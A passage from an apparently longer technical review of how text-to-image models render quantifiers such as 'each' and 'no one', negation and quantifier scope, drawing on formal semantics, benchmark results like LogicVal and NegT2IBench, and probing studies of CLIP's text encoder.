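"Each", "everyone" and "no one" determine how many members of a group a description applies to. They don't correspond to anything a viewer can look for in a picture, as "boy" and "ball" do, so a model can draw every noun in the prompt well and still get the sentence wrong.

### What the words contribute

Let G be the people in a group, and let H(x) mean that x is wearing a hat. The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is at least one", and ¬ means "not".

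| Sentence | Formula | In a group of five |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the group is wearing a hat | ∀x ∈ G: H(x) | All five wear hats |
| Someone in the group is wearing a hat | ∃x ∈ G: H(x) | At least one wears a hat |
| No one in the group is wearing a hat | ∀x ∈ G: ¬H(x) | Nobody wears a hat |

"Each" is like "everyone", except that it forces the distributive reading, in which the description is true of every member separately. Three boys holding a balloon may be sharing one, but if they are each holding a balloon, there are normally three.

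If a prompt says "each" or "everyone", one person drawn wrong makes the whole picture wrong, so large groups are harder than small ones. Suppose a model gives each person a hat 80% of the time, independently of the others. Everyone will have a hat in 51% of its pictures of three people (0.8³), but in only 26% of its pictures of six (0.8⁶). DALL·E 2 scored two out of four for three boys who each wear a hat, which is about what such a model would score whether or not it used the word "each".

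Leivada and colleagues group "each" with indefinite pronouns. That label suits "each is wearing a hat", where "each" replaces a noun phrase, but it suits "two cars each painted a different color" less well. Semanticists, including Brasoveanu and Dotlačil (2015) in *Sentence-internal same and its quantificational licensors*, usually call "each" a distributive quantifier. The classification matters here because the meaning of "different" depends on whether the sentence contains a distributive quantifier.

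### Different from each other, or different from before?

Brasoveanu (2011), in *Sentence-internal Different as Quantifier-internal Anaphora*, distinguishes two readings of "different". In "Mary recited 'The Raven', then Linus recited a different poem", it means different from "The Raven". But "every boy recited a different poem" can also mean that no two boys recited the same poem.

"Two cars each painted a different color" has the same two readings. Let a and b be the cars, and let C(x) be the color of car x:

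- **Different from each other:** C(a) ≠ C(b)
- **Different from before:** C(a) ≠ k and C(b) ≠ k, where k is a color that someone has already mentioned or that the cars used to be.

Two green cars can fit the reading "different from before" but not "different from each other". The first reading needs an earlier sentence to supply what the cars differ from, and a prompt usually has none. This is one reason why readers of the prompt with "each" expect two colors.

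For a group X of any size, the formula for "different from each other" is:

∀x, y ∈ X: if x ≠ y, then C(x) ≠ C(y)

Brasoveanu derives this meaning from the parts of the sentence. The distributive quantifier takes the members of the group two at a time, along with the poem or color that goes with each. "Different" requires the two poems or colors to be distinct for every pair, so two cars need one comparison and four cars need six. Without the quantifier, there is no second car for singular "different" to compare with, so the comparison has to be with something outside the sentence.

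This account fits English speakers' judgments about which sentences allow the reading. The examples about boys are Brasoveanu's, and the prompts about cars follow the same patterns:

| Example | Matching prompt | Can it mean "different from each other"? |
|---|---|---|
| The boys each recited a different poem | Two cars each painted a different color | Yes |
| Two boys recited a different poem | Two cars painted a different color | No |
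| Two boys recited different poems | Two cars painted different colors | Yes |

Brasoveanu credits Carlson with observing in 1987 that singular "different" needs a distributive expression for this reading. He credits Moltmann with adding in 1992 that the expression must be an overt word such as "each" or "every". Beck and others later worked out how singular and plural "different" diverge.

The "no" in the table is a little too strict. In *Licensing Sentence-internal Readings in English* (2012), Brasoveanu and Dotlačil had students read short scenarios, such as one about three bank managers who each buy a car, and rate the acceptability of sentences about them from 1 to 5. In the 39 students' answers that they analyzed, sentences with "a different" were most acceptable with "each", followed by "all", and least acceptable with "the" and "none". The gap between "each" and "the" was large, about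 1.3 standard deviations on the scale their statistical model estimates, but the ratings form a gradient, so some people can probably read "two cars painted a different color" as a request for two colors.

Leivada and colleagues write that this string "explicitly asks for discrete color schemes", but the semantics literature suggests that this reading is marginal at best without "each". This weakens their comparison of the two singular strings. DALL·E 2 drew mostly multicolored cars for both, which is little evidence that it missed what "each" contributes.

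The comparison with "two cars painted different colors" is sounder, since both that prompt and the one with "each" allow the intended reading. But Leivada and colleagues accept a mixed color scheme on a single car as a fair response to the plural wording, so that wording's perfect score may partly reflect an easier standard.

### Does a multicolored car count?

The formulas above assume that every car has one color, which has to be its main color. A red car and a blue car with matching white stripes then satisfy "each painted a different color", but two identical cars, both half red and half blue, do not. If "painted red" applied to any car with some red paint on it, the identical cars would also pass, because one could count as the red car and the other as the blue one, but no one would describe them that way.

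So Leivada and colleagues were right to reject the multicolored cars for the prompt with "each". The colors did differ, but within each car rather than between cars. DALL·E 2 may have applied "different" to the parts of a car, or the words "painted", "different" and "color" may have made colorful cars more likely. Testing the prompt "a car painted a different color" would help decide between these explanations. With one car there is no group to distribute over, so if that car also came out multicolored, the problem would be with "a different color" rather than "each".

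### "Everyone", "some" and "no one"

Sonkar, Liu and Baraniuk (2022), in *A Visual Tour of Current Challenges in Multimodal Language Models*, gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the prompt "No one in the group is wearing a hat" and versions beginning with "Some" and "Everyone". They concluded that the model could not distinguish between the three. The prompts were part of a survey of seven categories of function words (grammatical words such as pronouns, prepositions and conjunctions). The model did badly on nearly all of them, failing, for example, on oats "without milk".

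This is an early and informal result. The researchers inspected the pictures themselves and published samples without scores. The model drew a ball in a box when asked, but it drew similar pictures for other prepositions, so the researchers sensibly did not count this as understanding "in". Likewise, a picture of a group all wearing hats is poor evidence that a model understands "everyone" if "no one" produces the same picture.

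Later benchmarks include words like these but don't isolate them. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) groups prompts with "every", "all", "each" and "both" into one category called universality. A high score in such a category can be misleading, because these words often make no visible difference. For example, a model that ignored "each" would still tend to draw "three boys each wearing a hat" as three boys in hats. Current models can at least meet many simple requirements of this general kind. In *LogicVal* (2026), which builds prompts from logical formulas, Gemini-3-Pro-Image met most of the requirements on objects and plain counts perfectly.

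A direct test would add a control, "a group of people", to Sonkar's three prompts and measure the share of people with hats in each set of pictures. A model that processed "no one" correctly would draw no hats for that prompt, while one that responded only to the word "hat" would draw more hats than for the control.

### Something that is not a potato

There is evidence that naming a thing in a prompt makes DALL·E 3 draw it, even when the prompt excludes it. Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman (2024) tested the model on three kinds of prompt in *Relations, Negations, and Numbers*. They generated 18 pictures per prompt and showed them in a grid to online participants (178 across all the experiments), who clicked on every picture that matched the prompt.

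| Kind of prompt | Example | Average acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Physical relation (35 prompts) | a potato under a spoon | 45% |
| Negation, prompt passed on unchanged (6 prompts) | something that is not a potato | 12.3% |
| Negation, prompt rewritten by ChatGPT (6 prompts) | something that is not a potato | 40.7% |
| Number: one (6 prompts) | one fish | about 75% |
| Number: six (6 prompts) | six fish | about 9% |

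DALL·E 3's 45% on relations was a clear advance on DALL·E 2's 16.9% on similar prompts. Its most striking result was the 12.3% it scored on negation. Nearly everything is not a potato, so a model that ignored the prompt and drew something at random would have scored close to 100%. The low score means that including the word "potato" in the prompt led DALL·E 3 to draw potatoes, even when the word followed "not".

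Rewriting the prompt helped when it removed the name of the unwanted object. Conwell and colleagues judged that ChatGPT replaced the unwanted object with another, such as an apple, in about 13% of its rewrites. In 71% it kept the unwanted object in the text and added suggestions, and in 16% it changed nothing important. They expected replacements to succeed almost always and unchanged prompts to fail almost always. If so, the rewrites that added suggestions must have worked a little under 40% of the time to produce the overall success rate of 40.7%. Often the picture showed the unwanted object beside the suggested ones.

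When a commercial system handles "not" correctly, then, the language model that rewrote the prompt may be responsible. A correct image therefore doesn't by itself show that the text encoder and image generator can use negation.

DALL·E 3 drew the right number of objects reasonably well for one to three objects and poorly for four or more, so a prompt about five boys who each wear a hat would mostly test whether it can draw five boys. Two cars or three boys are about the right number for testing "each" with this model.

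### Negated and positive prompts compared

Negation is hard to measure because a picture can satisfy a negated prompt for the wrong reason. A prompt for a cup that isn't flying will nearly always produce a correct picture, because cups rarely fly. A model asked for a bench that isn't wooden can avoid drawing a wooden one by drawing no bench at all. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. Its 4,800 prompts negate colors, materials and relations that could plausibly appear, as in "a non-red cup" or "the backpack is not above the parking meter", and a picture passes only if it includes every object in the prompt. The paper also compares negated prompts with positive ones that have the same number of objects and statements, so that the effect of negation is not confounded with the effect of a prompt that specifies more.

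They generated 211,200 pictures with eleven model configurations and scored them with object detectors and other vision tools. On 600 pictures that people had also labeled, the automatic scores agreed with the majority label slightly better than individual annotators agreed with each other.

Nine of the eleven configurations did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one, by 22.7 points on average. The most common reason for failure across both kinds of statement (41.5% of failures) was that the picture showed what the prompt had ruled out.

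A lower score on negated prompts doesn't show that a model ignores negation altogether. One check is the 50% ceiling that also limits a model that ignores word order on reversed sentences. A picture that contains a cup shows either a red cup or a non-red cup, so a model that ignored "non-" would average at most 50% across the two prompts. The table applies this check to seven of the models, using the scores that Elfatairy and colleagues report:

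| Model | One positive statement | One negated statement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3% | 42.6% | 59.5% |
| BLIP3-o NEXT | 67.2% | 48.7% | 58.0% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 66.2% | 44.7% | 55.5% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2% | 54.8% | 55.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 67.5% | 35.2% | 51.4% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 63.7% | 31.4% | 47.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1% | 44.1% | 40.1% |

If the positive and negated prompts name comparable objects and properties, the top four models must be drawing different pictures when the prompt contains a negation. Qwen-Image scores too close to 50% to tell whether it does too, since chance alone can move each score by about two points. An average below 50% doesn't show whether a model responds to negation, because a picture with a missing object fails both prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the extreme case. Its higher score on negated statements need not reflect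 skill at negation, because a model that often fails to draw what the prompt asks for will also often fail to draw what the prompt forbids.

The same check gives different results for different categories. Across all the models, the score for color fell from 85.0% for positive prompts to 31.3% for negated ones, but the average of the two is 58.2%, so "non-red" did have some effect. Scores for proximity hardly changed (45.8% and 43.2%), but a model that ignored "not" completely could produce those figures, so they don't show that models handle "not near" well.

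The evidence on color lacks a control prompt that leaves out the color, which Elfatairy and colleagues propose as future work. Most cups aren't red, so a model that ignored "non-red" and drew any cup would probably pass more than 31.3% of the time. If images from the control prompt did pass more often than that, it would show that mentioning red makes a red cup more likely, just as mentioning a potato made DALL·E 3 more likely to draw one.

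None of this tests whether a model applies the negation to the right part of the sentence. A model could respond to "non-" by using less red overall, regardless of which object it belongs to. Comparing "a red cup and a non-red bowl" with "a non-red cup and a red bowl" would test syntax as well as negation, because the two phrases contain the same words and differ only in which object "non-" applies to.

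### How often the unwanted thing stays

*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger and more varied set of prompts. Each negated prompt, such as "There is not an ambulance on the road", is paired with a positive one, such as an ambulance on a rural highway. For the open models, both pictures in a pair start from the same random noise, so only the prompt differs.

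The clearest result comes from human ratings of pictures that versions of FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image drew from 300 pairs of positive and negated prompts. Annotators still saw the negated concept in 87.3% of the pictures made from negated prompts. Only 6.2% of the pairs had the concept clearly present in the positive picture and clearly absent from the negated one. The reverse happened in just 0.5% of pairs, so the models mostly fail to act on negation, or act on it too weakly, rather than getting it backwards.

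The automatic scores cover six models, three open and three closed. Each score is the estimated presence of the concept in the positive picture minus its estimated presence in the negated picture, so a perfect model gets 1 and a model that ignores negation gets 0. On identical prompts, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and the three open models averaged 0.027. Both figures are probably too low, because one of the three scoring tools gives nearly the same value whether or not the concept is present, and people found many more clean successes than the automatic method detected. GPT-Image-1.5's lead is more believable than either number, though people did not rate the closed models' pictures.

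The wording of the negation also matters. All three open models did best when the negated prompt used an ordinary word with the opposite meaning, such as "dirty" for "clean", and worst when it used a separate negative word, as in "no streetlights". FLUX.2 scored 0.058 on the first kind and 0.027 on the second. A model can draw something dirty from the word "dirty" alone, whereas "no streetlights" requires it to combine "no" with the noun and leave the streetlights out. "No one in the group is wearing a hat" also uses a separate negative word, and may be harder still because "no" comes at the start of the sentence and "hat" at the end.

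Some of the newest closed models appear to handle negation much better. People rated negation as the hardest skill in *GenAI-Bench* (2024), where DALL·E 3 beat its rivals on almost everything else. *UniGenBench++* (2025) lists a negation score of 85.7% for Google's Nano Banana Pro, compared with 45.0% for the older Stable Image Ultra. Nano Banana Pro scored 92.7% overall, so negation was still one of its weaker skills, but the model no longer generally failed at it. Elfatairy and colleagues point out that neither benchmark pairs its negated prompts with positive ones. Some of the 85.7% could therefore come from pictures that would have left the thing out anyway. Luck alone wouldn't explain such a large gap between two models on the same benchmark, though.

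### "Few" and "many"

"Few" and "many" also apply to a group, but they have no fixed threshold. Sonkar and colleagues again inspected samples and found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 did not capture the difference between "few oranges in the basket" and "many bananas in the basket". This small comparison is harder to interpret because the prompts also name different fruits.

DALL·E 3 is roughly sensitive to quantity. In a follow-up to their number experiment, Conwell and colleagues requested up to 96 objects and counted the results with twelve object detectors. The model generally drew more objects when they requested more, but it drew too many for most requests up to about 48, and its counts became more erratic as the requested number grew. Even this imprecise response to number could be enough to distinguish "few" from "many".

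Judge models may not be reliable enough to score such a test. *VAQUUM* (2025) compared how people and vision-language models describe amounts in pictures, and two of the models, InstructBLIP and Molmo, did not distinguish between "few", "some" and "many". A researcher could instead count the oranges in pictures generated for "few oranges in the basket" and "many oranges in the basket". Comparing the counts would show whether the word changes the picture, without having to define how many oranges count as "many".

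## Can models draw the different scopes of "every" and "a"?

"Every child is sitting on a bench" may mean that each child is on some bench or other, or that all the children are on the same one. The readings differ in quantifier scope, which is whether one quantifier depends on the other. In the first reading, "a bench" depends on "every child", so the bench can vary from child to child. "Everyone in the group is wearing a hat" also contains "every" and "a", but nobody notices an ambiguity because two people can't wear the same hat.

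### Two formulas for one sentence

Child(x) means that x is a child, Bench(y) means that y is a bench, and On(x, y) means that x is sitting on y. The symbol ∧ means "and", and → means "if ... then".

- **For every child, there is a bench:** ∀x (Child(x) → ∃y (Bench(y) ∧ On(x, y)))
- **There is one bench for all the children:** ∃y (Bench(y) ∧ ∀x (Child(x) → On(x, y)))

Linguists call the first reading surface scope, because the quantifiers in the formula come in the same order as in the sentence. They call the second inverse scope.

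Berzak and colleagues classify such sentences in LAVA as semantic rather than syntactic ambiguities, because the visible words group the same way under both readings. Many linguists nevertheless assume a hidden difference in structure, since a single structure with two meanings would violate the principle of compositionality. In either case, a model that grouped the visible words correctly would still have to determine the scope.

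The second formula entails the first, because if every child is sitting on the same bench, then every child is sitting on a bench. The first doesn't entail the second. If three children are each sitting on a different bench, the first formula is true and the second is false.

| Where three children are | For every child, there is a bench | There is one bench for all |
|---|---|---|
| All on the same bench | True | True |
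| Each on a different bench | True | False |
| Two on one bench, one on another | True | False |
| Two on a bench, one standing | False | False |

Every correct picture of the bench sentence's second reading is also a correct picture of its first. By contrast, a picture of "the boy looks at the girl with a telescope" fits both readings only if the model happens to draw a telescope for both people.

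This limits what a researcher can learn from counting pictures. Suppose a model draws the sentence 100 times, and the children share one bench in 70 pictures and use two or more benches in 30. The 30 fit only the first reading, but the 70 fit either one. So if the model uses a reading at all, it could be using the first one anywhere from 30% to 100% of the time.

Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, named quantifier scope as a challenge for text-to-image models but did not test it. They asked how many books there are in "three people holding a large book". One of their suggestions for ambiguous prompts in general is to draw an ambiguous picture. That is easy here, since one shared book fits both readings, but a user who wanted three books would still be disappointed.

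LAVA avoids the overlap by making one of the readings stricter. For "Claire and Bill moved a chair", one formula has a single chair, x. The other has two chairs, x and y, and requires x ≠ y, so a video of a shared chair matches only the first formula. Researchers could sort generated pictures the same way, into "same bench" and "different benches". They couldn't fairly use the stricter formula to mark a shared bench as wrong, because "Every child is sitting on a bench" is also true when the children share one.

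### What a fair picture test needs

The object has to be one that people share about as readily as they use separately. Benches, boats and blankets are suitable, but hats are not. Even then, a model may have seen far more pictures of one arrangement than of the other, so the test needs prompts that spell out each scene:

- All the children are sitting on the same bench.
- Each child is sitting on a different bench.

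Separate benches are a mistake for the first prompt, and a shared bench is a mistake for the second.

A further control is "The children are sitting on a bench", which most naturally describes one shared bench. If "every child" leads to separate benches more often than "the children" does, "every" has affected the picture. The groups should be small, as in a test of "each". The picture must also contain some children, because a formula that begins with "for every child" is true whenever there are no children.

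Putting "a" before "every" gives a more revealing test. On the surface reading of "A child climbed every tree", a single child climbed all the trees. The inverse reading is weaker and requires only that each tree was climbed by at least one child. If a different child climbed each tree, the sentence is true only on the inverse reading.

*Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (2025) used sentences in both orders, but with stories instead of pictures. It had 30 sentences of each kind in English and the same number in Chinese, and paired each sentence with one story that favored the surface reading and one that favored the inverse reading. For "Every child climbed a tree", the surface story had three children climbing three different trees. Someone who accepts that sentence after a story about a shared tree may have either reading in mind, because both are true of the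 story. If a different child climbs each tree, only the inverse reading of "A child climbed every tree" is true, so someone who accepts the sentence after that story must have the inverse reading in mind.

"A child is holding every balloon" would work better than a sentence about a child climbing every tree, because a still picture can show one child holding three balloons but can't easily show one child climbing three trees in turn. A picture of three children with a balloon each would fit only the inverse reading.

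### LogicVal's two orders

*LogicVal* reports the most detailed results on prompts with two quantifiers. Its prompts start out as formulas, so the intended scope of each one is known in advance. The scenes contain cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colors and two materials. Each prompt gives the total number of objects, from three to nine, and at least one constraint on them.

The constraints come from nine classes, two of which contain both quantifiers, in opposite orders. One class has the form "for every ..., there is ...", as in "Every cube object has a sphere object behind it". The other has the form "there is ... for every ...", as in a prompt for a cyan object to the right of every object in the top right region. A program generated 509 sets of constraints and checked whether any scene could satisfy each set. It then wrote each set in a short wording and a long one that spells out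 the scope.

GPT-Image-2, Gemini-3-Pro-Image, FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image each drew one picture per prompt and wording. Two of the researchers marked the position, shape, color and material of each object in all 3,887 pictures without seeing the prompts, so they couldn't give a picture the benefit of the doubt. A program then checked their descriptions against the formulas. However, only one person annotated each picture, so agreement between the annotators can't be measured.

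The table gives the results for seven of the nine classes, for prompts with one constraint:

| Kind of constraint | Example | Gemini-3-Pro-Image | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects (three classes) | A red object is in the scene | 91–98% | 72–75% |
| Conditional, with several objects | Only objects that are red can be to the right of any object | 53% | 30% |
| For every ..., there is ... | Every cube object has a sphere object behind it | 67% | 20% |
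| Number of objects | There are at least three red objects | 87% | 58% |
| Comparison of numbers | The count of sphere objects equals the count of red objects | 100% | 40% |

Both models did better on "there is ... for every ..." than on "for every ..., there is ...", although GPT-Image-2 didn't score above 60% on any "there is ... for every ..." template. The comparison is rough because the two classes contain only 20 and 30 prompts. A score of 67% on 30 prompts has a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

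FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image satisfied fewer than 4% of the single-constraint prompts, even after extra training on scenes of this kind. Their results are weak evidence about scope. About half of Qwen-Image's pictures and 14% of FLUX.1-dev's contained a deformed or unrecognizable object.

Gemini-3-Pro-Image returned only 833 of the 1,018 pictures. If it failed more often on difficult prompts, its scores are too high.

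### Why the order makes no difference to these scenes

It would be natural to take the scores of 67% and 20% as a measure of how well models handle scope. They can't be, because swapping the quantifiers in "Every cube object has a sphere object behind it" doesn't change which pictures are correct. The two formulas are:

- **For every cube, there is a sphere:** ∀x (Cube(x) → ∃y (Sphere(y) ∧ Behind(y, x)))
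- **There is one sphere for all the cubes:** ∃y (Sphere(y) ∧ ∀x (Cube(x) → Behind(y, x)))

The second entails the first, just as it does for the benches. But here the first also entails the second:

1. LogicVal's rules arrange all the objects in a single order from front to back. Of any two objects, one is behind the other, and if A is behind B and B is behind C, then A is behind C.
2. Suppose that every cube has some sphere behind it, and take the sphere that is farthest back.
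3. That sphere is at least as far back as the sphere behind any given cube, so it is behind every cube.

The same argument works for "left", "right" and "in front", as long as no object fits both descriptions. A model that always confused the two scopes would therefore do no worse on prompts like the one about the cubes and spheres. The argument doesn't work for "sitting on" or "holding", because these relations don't order the objects.

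Templates that specify an exact number, such as exactly three rubber objects behind each object in a region, are an exception, because swapping their quantifiers can change the correct picture. They were also among the hardest. On one such template, GPT-Image-2 got none of five pictures right and Gemini-3-Pro-Image got two.

GPT-Image-2 scored 20% overall and no higher than 20% on any of the four templates without an exact number, so exact numbers don't explain its low score. That is a poor result for prompts with such an easy solution. For example, a model can put a sphere behind every cube just by placing one sphere at the very back.

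Some pictures satisfied the constraint but failed because they had the wrong total number of objects. Ignoring the total raised GPT-Image-2's score on all single-constraint prompts from 58% to 83%, and Gemini-3-Pro-Image's from 85% to 89%. About 60% of GPT-Image-2's failures on these prompts were therefore due only to the wrong total. The proportion may differ for prompts with two quantifiers.

The long wording barely helped. GPT-Image-2's score rose from 58% to 61%, which could easily be chance, and the other models' scores hardly changed. The researchers conclude that making a constraint more explicit doesn't replace reasoning about it. But most of the prompts have only one quantifier, and in most of the others the order of the quantifiers doesn't matter, so clarifying the scope could correct little. The long wording might help much more with a prompt about children and benches, where the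 order matters.

### Conditions that depend on the layout

Gemini-3-Pro-Image's lowest class score was 53%, for conditional constraints on several objects. These also involve "every", though less visibly. The hardest template in the class produced the prompt "Only objects that are red can be to the right of any object". Logically, this means that for every pair of objects, if the first is to the right of the second, the first is red. So the leftmost object can be any color, and all the rest must be red. Gemini-3-Pro-Image drew one of five pictures correctly for this template, and GPT-Image-2 drew none correctly.

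The constraint is difficult because which objects must be red depends on where they are placed, unlike in "Every blue object is metal". An apparently accidental scope ambiguity in the benchmark's prompt may also contribute to the difficulty. "Any object" could mean "some object or other", as the formula requires, or "every other object". On the second reading, only the rightmost object has to be red, and a picture that satisfied it would usually fail the test.

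Scores fell as prompts combined more constraints. Gemini-3-Pro-Image satisfied 85% of prompts with one constraint, 48% of those with three and 20% of those with six. GPT-Image-2's score fell from 58% to 20% and then to zero. The researchers suggest that satisfying several constraints requires explicit reasoning about how to arrange the objects.

Much of the drop is simple arithmetic, however, as it was for hats in larger groups. The expected rates below assume that each constraint succeeds or fails independently:

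| Model | One constraint | Three: expected | Three: actual | Six: expected | Six: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 85% | 61% | 48% | 38% | 20% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 58% | 19% | 20% | 4% | 0% |

GPT-Image-2 did about as well as its single-constraint score predicts. Gemini-3-Pro-Image did worse than predicted. The constraints may have interfered with each other, or the gap may be chance, since there were only 25 prompts for each number of constraints. Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque likewise found that accuracy fell as prompts required more skills at once, even when the number of objects stayed the same.

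LogicVal also includes contradictory prompts, for which the models were told to draw an empty white scene. One prompt requires every object to be either rubber or metal, and then requires that no object be either. Gemini-3-Pro-Image left the scene empty for 23% of these prompts. The other three models did so for at most 2% and otherwise drew scenes that necessarily broke at least one rule. A system that worked out what a prompt requires before drawing should catch many of these contradictions. The low scores suggest that these models don't usually do this, or don't act on the result.

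### More dependencies, worse pictures

*FormalImG* (You, Shao and colleagues, ICML 2026) also uses prompts written as logical formulas. Its benchmark has 4,000 instructions at several levels of "structural compositional complexity", which increases with the number of semantic dependencies in an instruction rather than the number of concepts it combines. For example, a model can draw the two objects in "a red cube and a blue ball" separately, but in "every cube has a ball behind it", where the balls can go depends on where the cubes are.

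The researchers checked the pictures partly with a symbolic program and partly with a judge model. Performance clearly declined as complexity grew and was stable mainly at the low levels. They found that large language models already handle this kind of structure well in text, and conclude that the main bottleneck is turning language into a picture. *T2I-ReasonBench* (2026) reports a similar gap in the stronger of its 16 models, although many of the others also failed to understand complex prompts.

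A bottleneck at that step would fit GPT-Image-2's results on LogicVal, where most failures were miscounts and more explicit wording made little difference. It would also make a wrong picture weak evidence that a system got the scope wrong.

### What do models draw when the scope is ambiguous?

LogicVal and FormalImG measure whether a picture satisfies a formula the researchers chose beforehand. Neither shows which reading a model draws when a sentence allows two, and no published study appears to have tested this. Yamaki and colleagues' October 2026 review of earlier work covers picture-generation studies of attachment and ambiguous pronouns, but none that tests quantifier scope.

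The gap partly reflects how researchers built the benchmarks. Mehrabi and colleagues didn't keep a category for LAVA's scope sentences, such as "Someone moved the two chairs", in their Text-to-image Ambiguity Benchmark. Lee and colleagues then built LaViSA from that benchmark. Three of LaViSA's categories have "scope" in their names, but they concern adjectives, verbs and conjunctions. For example, one question is whether "flying" in "a horse and a bird flying" applies to the horse.

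The closest study tests models that interpret pictures rather than draw them. In *FOCUS*, Zhou, Lai and colleagues (2025) paired ambiguous sentences with pictures that show one of the readings. For "The woman and the boy held a book", they asked vision-language models whether the two held the same book and whether they held different books. Across the study's six types of ambiguity, even the best models gave the right pair of answers less than 60% of the time.

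DALL·E 3 made the pictures for this study from fully specified sentences, and the researchers discarded only about one for every ten they kept. The model could therefore probably draw both the shared book and the separate books, although the discard rate covers all six types and the researchers revised some prompts until they worked. The two researchers who selected the pictures agreed closely on which were valid (kappa = 0.93). People can evidently tell such scenes apart reliably, so a direct test of scope should be practical.

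Zhou and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people took "every kid climbed a tree" to mean that each kid climbed a different tree. They tested the vision-language models on three such sentences, and several models preferred the same reading whatever the picture contained. A judge model with that bias might report separate benches when the children are all on one, so it would be safer to have people count the benches.

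Image models may not share the preference for separate trees. A model that mostly reproduced familiar scenes could put all the children on one bench because photographs often show children that way. That picture would be correct on both readings, so it wouldn't show that the model had handled "every" incorrectly. A preference for the shared bench would be a demonstrable error only if the model kept drawing one bench when the prompt said that each child was on a different one.

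## Which part of the system works out the structure of the sentence?

If a picture shows the wrong person holding the telescope, the mistake may have arisen in the text encoder, the image generator or a prompt rewriter. Researchers have tried to find out which by examining the encoder's vectors, replacing them with simpler ones and tracing how the generator uses them.

### What CLIP's vectors contain

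Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the text encoder from CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. The captions it had to choose between usually described very different scenes, so the words alone were often enough to identify the right one. To match a picture of a dog chasing a man, CLIP only had to detect a dog and a man, unless another caption mentioned both. Training therefore did little to teach it who was chasing whom.

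CLIP does badly when it has to choose between captions that contain the same words in a different order. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reports that systems of this type score only slightly above chance on Winoground, which consists of such caption pairs. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) found the same with simpler scenes in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. Given a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, for example, CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and one with the colors swapped. It was right 50% to 56% of the time on three datasets, where guessing would be right half the time.

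But this test involves two encoders, one for text and one for pictures. Koishigarina and colleagues examined the text vectors alone and found that they did contain information about which color belonged to which object. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict, for example, the color of the cube from the vector for "blue cylinder and red cube". The probes were right at least 99% of the time on new combinations, compared with 12% to 25% for guessing. CLIP's two encoders recorded the pairings in different ways. Multiplying the text vectors by a single learned matrix raised the matching accuracy on one dataset from 58% to 95%.

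A successful probe is still weak evidence that an encoder represents syntax. As a check, the researchers trained a text encoder only to detect which colors a caption mentions, a task that doesn't require linking colors to objects. Probes on that encoder were right 85% of the time, perhaps because its vectors kept traces of word order.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that the vector for a phrase with two nouns is close to the sum of the vectors for the separate nouns. This is compatible with the probe results, since the small difference between the phrase's vector and the sum could encode the pairing. *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models* (2023) found that some prompts reconstructed from their text vectors had the right words in the wrong order.

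These studies mostly concern the one vector that CLIP produces for a whole text, whereas Stable Diffusion uses a separate vector for each token. Yamaki and colleagues argue that the token vectors probably represent relations poorly too, because CLIP's training shapes them only indirectly. That is plausible, but it is an inference.

*Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that each token's vector depends only on that token and those before it. In "the boy looks at the girl with a telescope", the vectors for "boy" and "girl" would be the same if the sentence ended at "girl", so only the vectors from "with" onward can record who has the telescope. These include the vectors for the padding, the blank tokens that bring every prompt to the same length.

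### One word in two roles

In "a fish and a gold ingot", "gold" describes the ingot and nothing else. Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, tested whether DALL·E 2 respects this kind of constraint. They generated 12 pictures for each prompt and, for two of the three kinds of error, compared them with pictures for a control prompt:

| Kind of error | Example | Pictures with the error | Control pictures with the same feature |
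|---|---|---|---|
| One word drawn in two senses (17 prompts) | "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium" shows the animal and a baseball bat | 80% | no control |
| A description also applied to another object (6 prompts) | "A fish and a gold ingot" shows a golden fish | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| An object's name also affects another object (10 prompts) | "A seal is opening a letter" shows a sealed letter | 92.5% | 6.6% |

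Rassin and colleagues wrote these prompts to provoke the errors, so the percentages don't measure how common such errors were in ordinary use. In the clearest case, a golden fish appeared in all 12 pictures for "a fish and a gold ingot", although the syntax ties "gold" to the ingot. No golden fish appeared in the pictures for "a fish and an ingot".

Some of the other controls are less convincing. "A zebra and a street" produced a crosswalk in 10 of 12 pictures, and "a zebra and a gravel street" never did. Gravel streets don't normally have crosswalks, so the crosswalks would have disappeared even if the zebra had nothing to do with them. "A horse and a street" would have been a fairer comparison.

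Sometimes the leak didn't depend on a particular word. "A tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site" produced both kinds of crane, the bird and the machine, without using the word "crane", but "A bird and a construction site" did not. DALL·E 2 seems to have turned the description into the concept of a crane, which then affected the rest of the scene.

OpenAI's researchers had suggested that DALL·E 2 mixed up attributes because CLIP's vectors don't explicitly bind attributes to objects. Rassin and colleagues couldn't test this, and left open whether the encoder, the generator or both were at fault.

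### Replacing a sentence with words and positions

In June 2026, Spingarn and colleagues published their experiment with context-free vectors, using models they could open up. For a word w at position k in the prompt, they replaced the usual vector with an average:

v(w, k) = (1/n)·Σᵢ e(w, k, Sᵢ)

S₁ to Sₙ are unrelated sentences that also have w at position k, and e(w, k, Sᵢ) is the vector that the encoder gives w in Sᵢ. For "the dog chases the man", the vector for "dog" becomes the average of its vectors in other sentences with "dog" as the second word, such as "a dog sleeps on the sofa". Once every word's vector has been averaged this way, none contains anything specific to this dog, this man or this chase.

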